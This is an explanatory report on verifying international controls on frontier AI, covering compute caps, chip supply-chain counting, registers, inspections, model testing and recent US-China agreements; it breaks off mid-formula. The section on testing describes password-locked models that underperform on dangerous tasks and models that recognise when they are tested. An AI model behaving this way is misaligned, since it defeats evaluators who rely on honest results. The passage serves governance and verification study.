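# Verifying Frontier AI Controls Across Borders and Protecting the States and Peoples Outside Their Making

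## What does it mean to verify a control on frontier AI across borders?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI that exists at a given time. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have discussed rules for it that would bind more than one country, mainly because they fear it could help people build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could escape human control. A control is a rule that limits or sets conditions on developing, deploying or supplying frontier AI. Verifying a control means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party follows it.

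As of early December 2026, no treaty known to be in force both limits frontier AI and provides for verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the arrangement includes no means of verification or enforcement.

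### Models, chips and compute

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Developers set the weights by training. They feed the model text, compare its guess at what comes next with the real continuation, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further by rewarding correct solutions or answers that people prefer. After training, the developer runs the model for its users, which engineers call inference. Each request requires new calculations with the finished weights.

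Both stages come down to multiplying and adding decimal numbers in enormous quantities. One such operation is a FLOP (a floating-point operation). A total in FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which at its peak performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Real training runs get less out of it, perhaps 40 per cent. Suppose a company runs 10,000 of these chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

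10,000 × (0.4 × 10^15) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

One chip would need almost 2,500 years for the same job. Frontier training therefore happens in data centres, and a large run is hard to pass off as something else, since 10,000 H100s correspond to a facility of roughly 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The example is also small compared with frontier development in early 2025, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

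A popular AI service needs thousands of chips for inference because it answers millions of people at once. A single answer takes very little computing power, so a small operator needs far fewer chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that creating one of the largest models took tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas someone who downloads a finished open model can modify it and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars. Creating a frontier model therefore requires a large physical installation that a rule can target, but most later uses of the model do not.

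Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. A compute threshold is the amount of computing power above which a rule applies, and a treaty can state it as a total or as a speed. If the threshold were a total of 10^25 FLOP (an illustrative figure, since actual proposals vary), the 10,000 chips above would cross it in 29 days, and 1,000 chips would cross it in nine or ten months. A threshold in FLOP per second would cover a facility because of its size, regardless of how its owner had used it so far.

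Compute is easier to check than the models themselves. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers cannot reliably establish many properties of their own models, because the science of reading a model's inner workings is too immature. Frontier AI requires compute, which takes up physical space that outsiders can detect. Its owner can measure it and deny it to others, whereas data and algorithms are very easy to copy. Its production is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity instead but decided against it because electricity has so many other uses.

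### Rule, verification, enforcement

Arguments about AI treaties often go wrong by confusing a rule with its verification or enforcement. The rule sets out what a party must or must not do. Verification yields evidence about whether the party does it. Enforcement is whatever others then do to prevent, stop or penalise a violation. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies handle verification and enforcement. As Baker and colleagues point out, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. A violator may therefore go unpunished even if the agency does its part perfectly.

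Recent AI agreements show that a rule can exist without a check that other states would trust. The US Treasury Secretary said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this commitment, so there is no agreed text to check conduct against. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September does include a check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. But IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, and a foreign government would have little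 reason to rely on an auditor whom the company selects and pays.

Hardware can both verify and enforce a control. A chip with tamper-proof locks that block a forbidden computation would prove compliance by making the violation impossible. Most of the methods under discussion only supply evidence, which somebody then has to act on.

A developer can verifiably comply with a rule that fails to serve its purpose. An inspector might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train, but the model might still be dangerous, for instance because its developer had found a more efficient algorithm. Baker and colleagues treat writing technical rules that serve their purpose as a separate, unsolved problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims before discussing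 how to check them.

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Besides detecting violations, they write, it can deter parties from attempting them and give compliant parties a way to show that they comply. This last purpose deserves more attention than it usually gets. A state that has accepted a demanding limit wants its rivals to know that it is keeping to it, because otherwise they may break the limit themselves out of suspicion.

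### Why borders make it hard

In principle, a government can order a company in its territory to open its records to inspection. Three things make that insufficient for frontier AI.

Frontier AI can cause harm outside the country where it is developed. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a carelessly secured AI system makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Even a state that secures its own systems perfectly faces this danger from systems developed elsewhere.

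That state may also have weakened its own AI industry for little gain in safety, which is the usual argument against acting alone. Baker and colleagues find versions of it in Washington, where technology lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead, and in China, where participants in the debate described failure to develop as the greatest threat to security. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two states would rather have both hold back than have both race, but each does best if it races while the other holds back. Both will race if they play only once and cannot check on each other.

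The solution that Harack and colleagues describe depends on repetition. Mutual restraint can become stable if the two states expect to keep dealing with each other, and if each can detect the other's cheating (verification) and respond to it (enforcement). Fast detection can even make up for impatience, since a state caught within a week gains only a week's advantage. But a government that believed one secret training run would give it a permanent lead would not fear later retaliation, so it would lose most of this reason for restraint. It is hard to know how many officials believe this, but talk of winning an AI race suggests that some do.

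Verification can also require the consent of the state being inspected. States can learn some things about each other unilaterally, through satellites and spies, and for some weapons that has been enough. Harack and colleagues mention the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspectors because nobody thought it feasible to hide a naval build-up. A satellite can also show a large data centre, but the inspected state has to cooperate for others to learn which computation the chips inside are performing.

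Cooperation of this kind has failed over small differences. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow would accept only three, in part because it suspected that inspectors would spy. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, which the inspections had been meant to detect. AI raises the same suspicion more strongly, because the weights and training code that an inspector would want to see are what a rival would most like to steal, and military or intelligence work may run in the same buildings.

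The consent of two governments would also not be enough, because any country that hosts thousands of AI chips could misuse them or rent them to a party that wanted to hide a training run from its inspectors. Governments may know less about their own developers than a treaty would assume. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene newspaper analysis from November 2026, reports that no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Washington would have to collect this information before it could share it under a treaty.

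### Four tasks for a verifier

Baker and colleagues give the clearest account of what checking a rule on large-scale AI would involve. They borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover tries to show that it complies, honestly or otherwise, and the Verifier examines the evidence. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute first declare, confidentially, what they own and what they do with it. The Verifier then has four tasks, labelled 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.

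1. Confirm that the declared work took place as stated (1A). The developer really did train this model, on this data, with this much compute.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires (1B). A declaration can be truthful and still describe a violation.
3. Account for all the work in known data centres (2A), so that nobody slips an extra training run in among the declared ones.
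4. Rule out hidden data centres, and hidden collections of chips in scattered places, that are large enough for a violation (2B).

The logic is simple. If all the declared work is compliant and there is no undeclared work, then all the work is compliant.

A hypothetical case shows how the tasks differ. A treaty allows training runs above 10^25 FLOP only for models that pass a test showing they do not help with biological weapons. A company with 10,000 H100s declares one run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, just under the threshold. The Verifier has to find out whether that run produced the model on the company's servers, or whether the model took far more compute than declared (task 1). If the true figure is above the threshold, someone has to test the model (task 2). The data centre could have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in those 90 days, and the declared run accounts for about a quarter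 of that. The rest might be idle time, customer traffic or an undeclared second run (task 3). Even a complete account of this data centre would not cover another one two provinces away (task 4).

A Prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the Verifier performs worst. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest task is, so good methods for checking declared training runs are worth little if a large data centre can stay hidden. They admit that this rule of thumb ignores a Prover who commits small violations under several tasks that together exceed the overall limit. One remedy is to set the limit for each task well below the overall limit, for instance at half.

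The scheme covers only large-scale activity, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose this scope partly to spare small users from surveillance and partly because small violations fall within the margins of error of most measuring methods. They concede that this leaves a gap, because a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to do harm.

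Other researchers now place their work within the same four tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident record of all data entering and leaving a data centre, addresses tasks 1 and 3 and explicitly excludes hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten instead separate the search for existing chips from the tracking of future ones. They argue that a verifier who tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

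### States that are neither Prover nor Verifier

Most states have no place in this scheme. They host no frontier developer, so they have no compliance of their own to prove, and they lack both a treaty right to inspect developers elsewhere and the intelligence services to monitor them without one. Even a rich country can be close to this position. According to Delo, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, although Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly 90 million dollars, about six times that of its American counterpart.

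Other governments make the decisions that matter to these states. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which US authorities use export controls to decide which American models reach the general public and which go only to approved users. MacCarthy sees China moving towards something similar. VOA reported that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. People in outside states may be harmed by a model, but they cannot vote for or against the officials who make these choices. Even if the United States and China verified a treaty to each other's full satisfaction, it would not by itself give a third government an inspector, a copy of the findings or a part in setting the threshold.

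## Which controls can be verified, and which have governments accepted?

Verifiers cannot directly observe the danger from a frontier model, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of chips in a building, a test score or a record of who approved a missile strike. A control should therefore be judged on whether outsiders can verify compliance and whether compliance would make a catastrophe much less likely. Controls that do well on one criterion often do badly on the other.

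Harack and colleagues rate several types of agreement on visibility, assuming they start either today or after five years of serious preparation. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could also verify the sharing of chips or of knowledge about risks, provided the sender can tolerate some chance of misuse. Rules about the computations inside data centres, including training and inference, are rated "no" for today and "yes" after five years. Over the same period, the rating for detecting and responding to AI emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe", and the rating for regulating AI-enabled weapons rises from "very limited" to "limited".

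These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic technical assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss. They also assume, optimistically, that governments will want verification and pay for it. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme covering a few key data centres might take about a year, and that wider coverage might take one to three years of intense effort.

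### Caps on training compute

Breaches of a cap on training compute are fairly easy to detect. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research explains that large-scale training stands out because thousands of chips have to exchange data at high speed. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley group that argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) A verifier who has seen samples of a data centre's ordinary work can learn which patterns of power use and network traffic don't indicate a breach.

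MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for danger. The most capable models have tended to be those trained with the most compute. But a developer can use an existing model to write training data for a new one, which may then be more capable than its training compute suggests. Harack and colleagues think this would be very hard for a verifier to detect, since the algorithm and the compute total may both look ordinary.

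Those who want a cap disagree widely about where to set it. Four proposals from 2025 would ban any training run above a strict limit: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the thresholds below. The last column, added here, shows how long 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take to reach each strict limit.

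| Proposal | Strict limit on a training run | Lower level that triggers oversight | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 8 years |

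The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would forbid training at a scale that frontier developers have already passed, so it amounts to a halt. A cap of 10^27 would allow a run about thirty times the size of the 90-day example in the previous section. Miotti and colleagues also set a strict limit on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets one of 10^20, roughly that of 100,000.

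### How a fixed cap loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / r^t after t years. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^25 FLOP because models of that size start to become dangerous, and suppose r is 3. After two years the same capability takes

10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

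A developer could then train the dangerous model with about a ninth of the compute that the treaty allows. The data centre with 10,000 H100s would need just over three days instead of 29. Every inspection would correctly find that the developer had complied with the treaty.

The true rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall per year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months. After two years, the capability that took 10^25 FLOP would still take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow end of that range, and less than 4 × 10^23 at the fast end. A single rate may also be too simple. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who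 found that several of the most important improvements bring different gains at small and large scale.

The parties could lower the cap regularly, and Harack and colleagues advise that any such rule allow for quick revision. The parties could also set the initial cap below the smallest model that anyone believes to be a serious threat. If r is 3, a tenfold margin would last about two years.

However, lowering the cap makes verification harder, because the rule then covers smaller facilities and more organisations are able to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a verifier could still track new chips and supervise known data centres, at a higher cost, but that the search for hidden capacity would fail first. A fixed cap is therefore easier to verify but protects less each year. Lowering it maintains that protection only until the verifier can no longer find the facilities that matter.

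### Limits on chips

A treaty could limit the number of chips, or how their owners connect them, instead of limiting training runs. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI. They would also learn few secrets, which Harack and colleagues see as the main advantage of such blunt measures.

One blunt measure is a "fixed set" rule. It lets a group of a few dozen chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allows only a slow connection to the outside, so that many groups cannot easily train one large model together. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart, who wanted to make large training runs about a hundred times harder even after likely advances in distributed training. This would require limiting the connection to about one megabit per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet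 connection. At that speed, even loading a model onto the chips becomes a problem.

Chip limits are a poor proxy for danger because the same chips have harmless uses. A limit strict enough to stop a dangerous training run would also delay much ordinary work. MIRI suggests chips that can run models but not train them. Today's inference chips would not be suitable, because a determined state might still manage to train models on them.

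### Bans on research

If better algorithms make a compute cap less effective, governments could try to restrict the research that produces them. Scher examines how they might verify such a ban, using the 2025 draft treaty he wrote with colleagues as the framework. He leaves open which research to forbid.

Much of this research leaves hardly any physical trace. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could deliver in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of this size in the world. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to detect.

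A verifier could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI, and many of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue are directed at them. Whistleblowers could earn rewards, as they do from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over two billion dollars since 2010. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Scher expects criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

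A secret team might still discover a better algorithm on a few chips. To get the full benefit, it would want a large data centre. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor nearly all large data centres and could review their training code for unfamiliar methods. This seems to be one of the more promising ideas in the catalogue, because inspectors could catch the team when it needs scarce equipment. The review would fail if the team had a large hidden data centre of its own.

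Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating research makes it worse. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs chips but few human experts, so fewer people can be interviewed or blow the whistle. A treaty might try to keep models from gaining this ability by limiting computer code to, say, 5 per cent of a model's training data and capping its score on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

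Formal inspection rights may not help much either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Scher warns that governments could abuse the machinery of a research ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. He is uncertain how easily states could verify a ban, but his evidence suggests that it would restrain companies and universities much more reliably than a government running a secret programme.

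### Why a test result is harder to verify than a chip count

Tests before deployment measure danger much more directly than compute totals do. If governments worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they learn more from testing for that ability than from a total in FLOP. But it is harder for a rival state to rely on a test result.

Inspectors from two rival states can count the racks in the same data centre, and recount them if they disagree. Tests of a model are less conclusive, because they can prove that it breaks a rule but not that it complies. A model that gives correct instructions for making a pathogen has shown that ability, but if it gives none, the testers have learned only that their questions did not bring the ability out. Harack and colleagues therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and they note that users often keep discovering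 new abilities for months after a release.

A dishonest developer could exploit this by training a model to perform badly on dangerous tasks unless the request contains a password. Testers usually look for hidden abilities by training the model further, but this strengthens abilities the model already shows some sign of, and a well-locked model may show none. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which existing methods do not handle well. The developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it deploys. MIRI suggests running tests inside sealed hardware that confirms the tested and deployed models have the same weights, but doubts that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

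Secrecy is another difficulty in testing models, though counting chips mostly avoids it. The Verifier has to hide its test questions, or the Prover will train the model to pass them. But the Prover has good reason to inspect the questions, because they could reveal military secrets. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the Verifier could use a supposed safety test to find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so find a weakness in the Prover's forces. Each side then wants to check the other's checks, and there is no obvious point at which this would stop. Assessors from neutral states might help, but Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

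Better methods would narrow these gaps. MIRI thinks the science of testing might catch up if a treaty slowed development, though in 2026 capabilities were still outpacing the evaluators. For now, it seems wiser to use tests alongside a compute cap than in place of one.

### Security of model weights

Rules on securing model weights have a similar weakness. Inspectors can check that a data centre has no internet connection, or that equipment at its boundary records everything that leaves, but they cannot confirm that nobody copied the weights last year. A single theft would defeat the control, because modifying a finished model takes so few resources. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Inspecting the defences also reveals their weaknesses to a rival, and the rules cannot protect weights that developers have already published.

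Securing model weights has one advantage over a compute cap because companies already want to protect their models from theft, so complying with the treaty means doing more of what they would do anyway. Secure weights would also make other controls more practical. MIRI argues that a verifier might be able to monitor every running copy of a model if the weights stayed in a small number of data centres.

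### Incident notification and human control of weapons

Other countries can check a state's promise to report serious AI incidents only when the news gets out some other way. Harack and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret, and they do not expect states to report even very important events reliably. Other countries may notice an attack on their own computers, but a near miss inside a laboratory may have no foreign witness. If no reports arrive, that could mean either that there were no incidents or that someone is hiding them. Incidents are still good evidence of danger because they show what systems have actually done, and an early warning may help other countries even if they cannot be sure of receiving the next one.

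Human control of military decisions is among the hardest rules to verify. From the outside, an attack may look the same whether a person or a program ordered it. Harack and colleagues consider several remedies:

- Inspectors could examine a weapon to confirm that its onboard AI cannot fire it. But an automated system elsewhere could send the order to fire.
- The owner could show that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. But almost any detail of a weapon's design may help an enemy to defeat it.
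- Inspectors could approve the software. But the owner can replace it after they leave.
- The weapon could keep a sealed record of its decisions, which neutral analysts would open later, perhaps years after a war. Other states might not be willing to wait so long.

Even a perfect record would show only that a person was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every target within two seconds exercises very little judgement but still satisfies a rule that requires human involvement.

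### What governments have accepted

By these standards, the leading developer states have mostly agreed to things that are hard to check. Besides their dialogue, they agreed in September 2026 on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In a crisis, a quick explanation through this channel might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither side can use it to discover an incident that the other wants to conceal, and the US government may not know of every incident at home.

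Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An air-defence system that chooses and shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first, broader version but might be acceptable under the second.

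Bessent left other points open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The Chinese account is also more general than the American one. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Báo Gia Lai's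 *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reports that both governments included this in their summaries. The 2024 commitment is much narrower, but it is clearer that both sides made it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI, but no one can verify these until the governments state what they are. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports the phrase without listing the guardrails, and the White House had not answered a request for further comment by publication.

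Controls inside the United States are more concrete, though still voluntary. A foreign government could easily find out whether the six companies in the White House accord had hired their auditors, but that would reveal very little about the companies' models. The government might learn more from the auditors' findings, if it could see and trust them.

The US government likewise relies on voluntary testing before release, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The article also reports that the government temporarily halted two of Anthropic's models in June on security grounds, so it can intervene quickly when it wants to. Other states can see that a model is no longer available, but not the evidence behind the decision or the cases in which officials chose not to act.

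None of these arrangements caps training compute or the number of chips, the two controls that outsiders could observe most easily. One likely reason is that such limits would require the parties to give up something they value. Endorsing human control is much easier, particularly if nobody will check. A more hopeful explanation is that the two rivals may be starting with what they can agree on, which would fit Harack and colleagues' recommendation to introduce verification gradually. Whether the next round produces a written text and some way to check it will show which explanation is right.

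### How far Washington and Beijing might go

Trump's statements leave some room for a bilateral agreement but little for a global one. He has rejected "globalist regulation" and said that Washington would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential, though VOA also quotes him as saying at the APEC summit that "we have to watch it". Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration that holds this view can accept rules about weapons or incidents, but would find it very hard to accept a common cap on training.

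China officially favours human control and cooperation on risk, but it is also suspicious of American safety rules. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology. The post criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. The United States can therefore see a control on who may use a model as a safety measure while China sees it as containment, and better verification would not resolve that disagreement.

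Both governments have backed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that the United States presented to the Group of 20 large economies in September. Eastland reports that the principles call for separate rules for each sector and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, which is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate. The US Commerce Secretary said that all G20 nations had endorsed the text. But Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that Washington had announced it would not invite South Africa's government to any G20 meeting during the US presidency of the group, so the Secretary's claim presumably covers only the governments present.

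As of early December, G20 leaders are due to consider the principles in Florida on the 14th and 15th. Agreement on anything stronger looks unlikely. The group's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in October, as The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reports.

Some of the strongest calls for restraint have come from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and wrote that researchers would have to depart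 from the "default path". VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

Evaluators inside the companies would see far more than the governments' current agreements allow any foreign state to see. Whether they could help verify a treaty would depend on who chose them, what they could examine, and whether they could report to anyone outside the United States.

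## Can the world's AI chips be counted, and could a large data centre stay hidden?

Evaluators inside an AI company can only examine the data centres they know about. To rule out others, a verifier can account for all AI chips, leaving too few to fill a secret site, or search for the site itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose doing both but relying mainly on counting chips. Very few factories can make AI chips, whereas data centres are numerous and most have little to do with AI. When the report came out, AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. Inspectors who tried to visit every data centre would also repeatedly ask to enter buildings that run classified government networks.

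### From the lithography machine to the server rack

Lithography machines use light to print an AI chip's circuits on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced processors. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies AI processors with data fast enough to avoid idle time. A packaging plant then joins each processor to its memory. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield.

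Inspectors could count at each step of production and compare the results. As an invented example, suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory. The memory makers report sending 6.6 million stacks to a packaging plant, which reports one million finished chips. That leaves 600,000 stacks unexplained, enough for 100,000 chips. Some may have broken and others may be in storage, but inspectors would know where to start asking. To falsify the count, a state would need several companies in different countries to submit matching false reports.

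Counting gets harder once the finished chips go on sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell, or through a few big distributors that supply many small, scattered resellers. Inspectors get another good chance to count when someone installs the chips in a data centre, if they know which one.

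Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation, refusing transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. They expect that this would be enough today. If it failed, governments could halt all production, because so few plants make the chips. A secret factory for frontier chips seems infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. Simpler chips might one day be enough to violate the agreement, but a factory making them would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

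In making this judgement, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the technology. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and objections about sovereignty, which could easily be harder to overcome. China, for instance, would have to let inspectors count Huawei's AI chips at the factory. The opportunity may also be temporary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips with built-in verification features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, other countries may have enough production of their own to make the supply chain much harder to monitor.

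### Registers and inspections

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner has to update it after every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. It would begin with self-reporting, as existing rules do. The EU places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

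Inspectors can test a register by sampling it. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few. The samples can be surprisingly small. If a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, 1 per cent of the entries are false. Inspectors who ask to see n chips at random will find at least one missing with a probability of about

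1 − 0.99^n

A sample of 300 chips gives 95 per cent confidence. If the state had moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same confidence. The calculation assumes that the missing chips had been registered and that the owner cannot pass off something else as the chip the inspectors asked for.

Much of the practical difficulty lies in the second assumption. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to check that exported chips are still where they should be. They wrote for the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, but they think the same methods could also be used for a treaty.

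| Method | What happens | Main weakness | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and delivery records | Forged papers and obscure company structures | Low |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers on the racks with the register | High cost, false labels | High |
| Remote video inspection | Inspectors watch through fixed cameras, or direct staff who carry one | Staged or AI-generated footage | Medium |
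| Random return request | The owner has to send a particular chip to an inspector within a day or two | Counterfeit chips | High |
| Signal delay | The chip answers a message, and the delay limits how far away it can be | No answer until someone installs the chip | High |

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. US prosecutors have accused three men of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to examine the labels for tampering and check that the machines work. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it. During a video inspection, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a rack the auditor chooses, which makes it harder to prepare a fake.

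Return requests are the least familiar idea on the list and, for an ordinary data centre, perhaps the least disruptive. The owner would ship the requested chip to a nearby embassy or trade office, and the short deadline would make it hard to retrieve the chip from another country in time. Staff at an American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of a million chips would make 4,500 replacements a year, compared with 300 for the sample above. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a counterfeit.

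### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checking location by signal delay needs no visit and no shipping. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres cannot exceed the limit

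d ≤ 200 × t / 2

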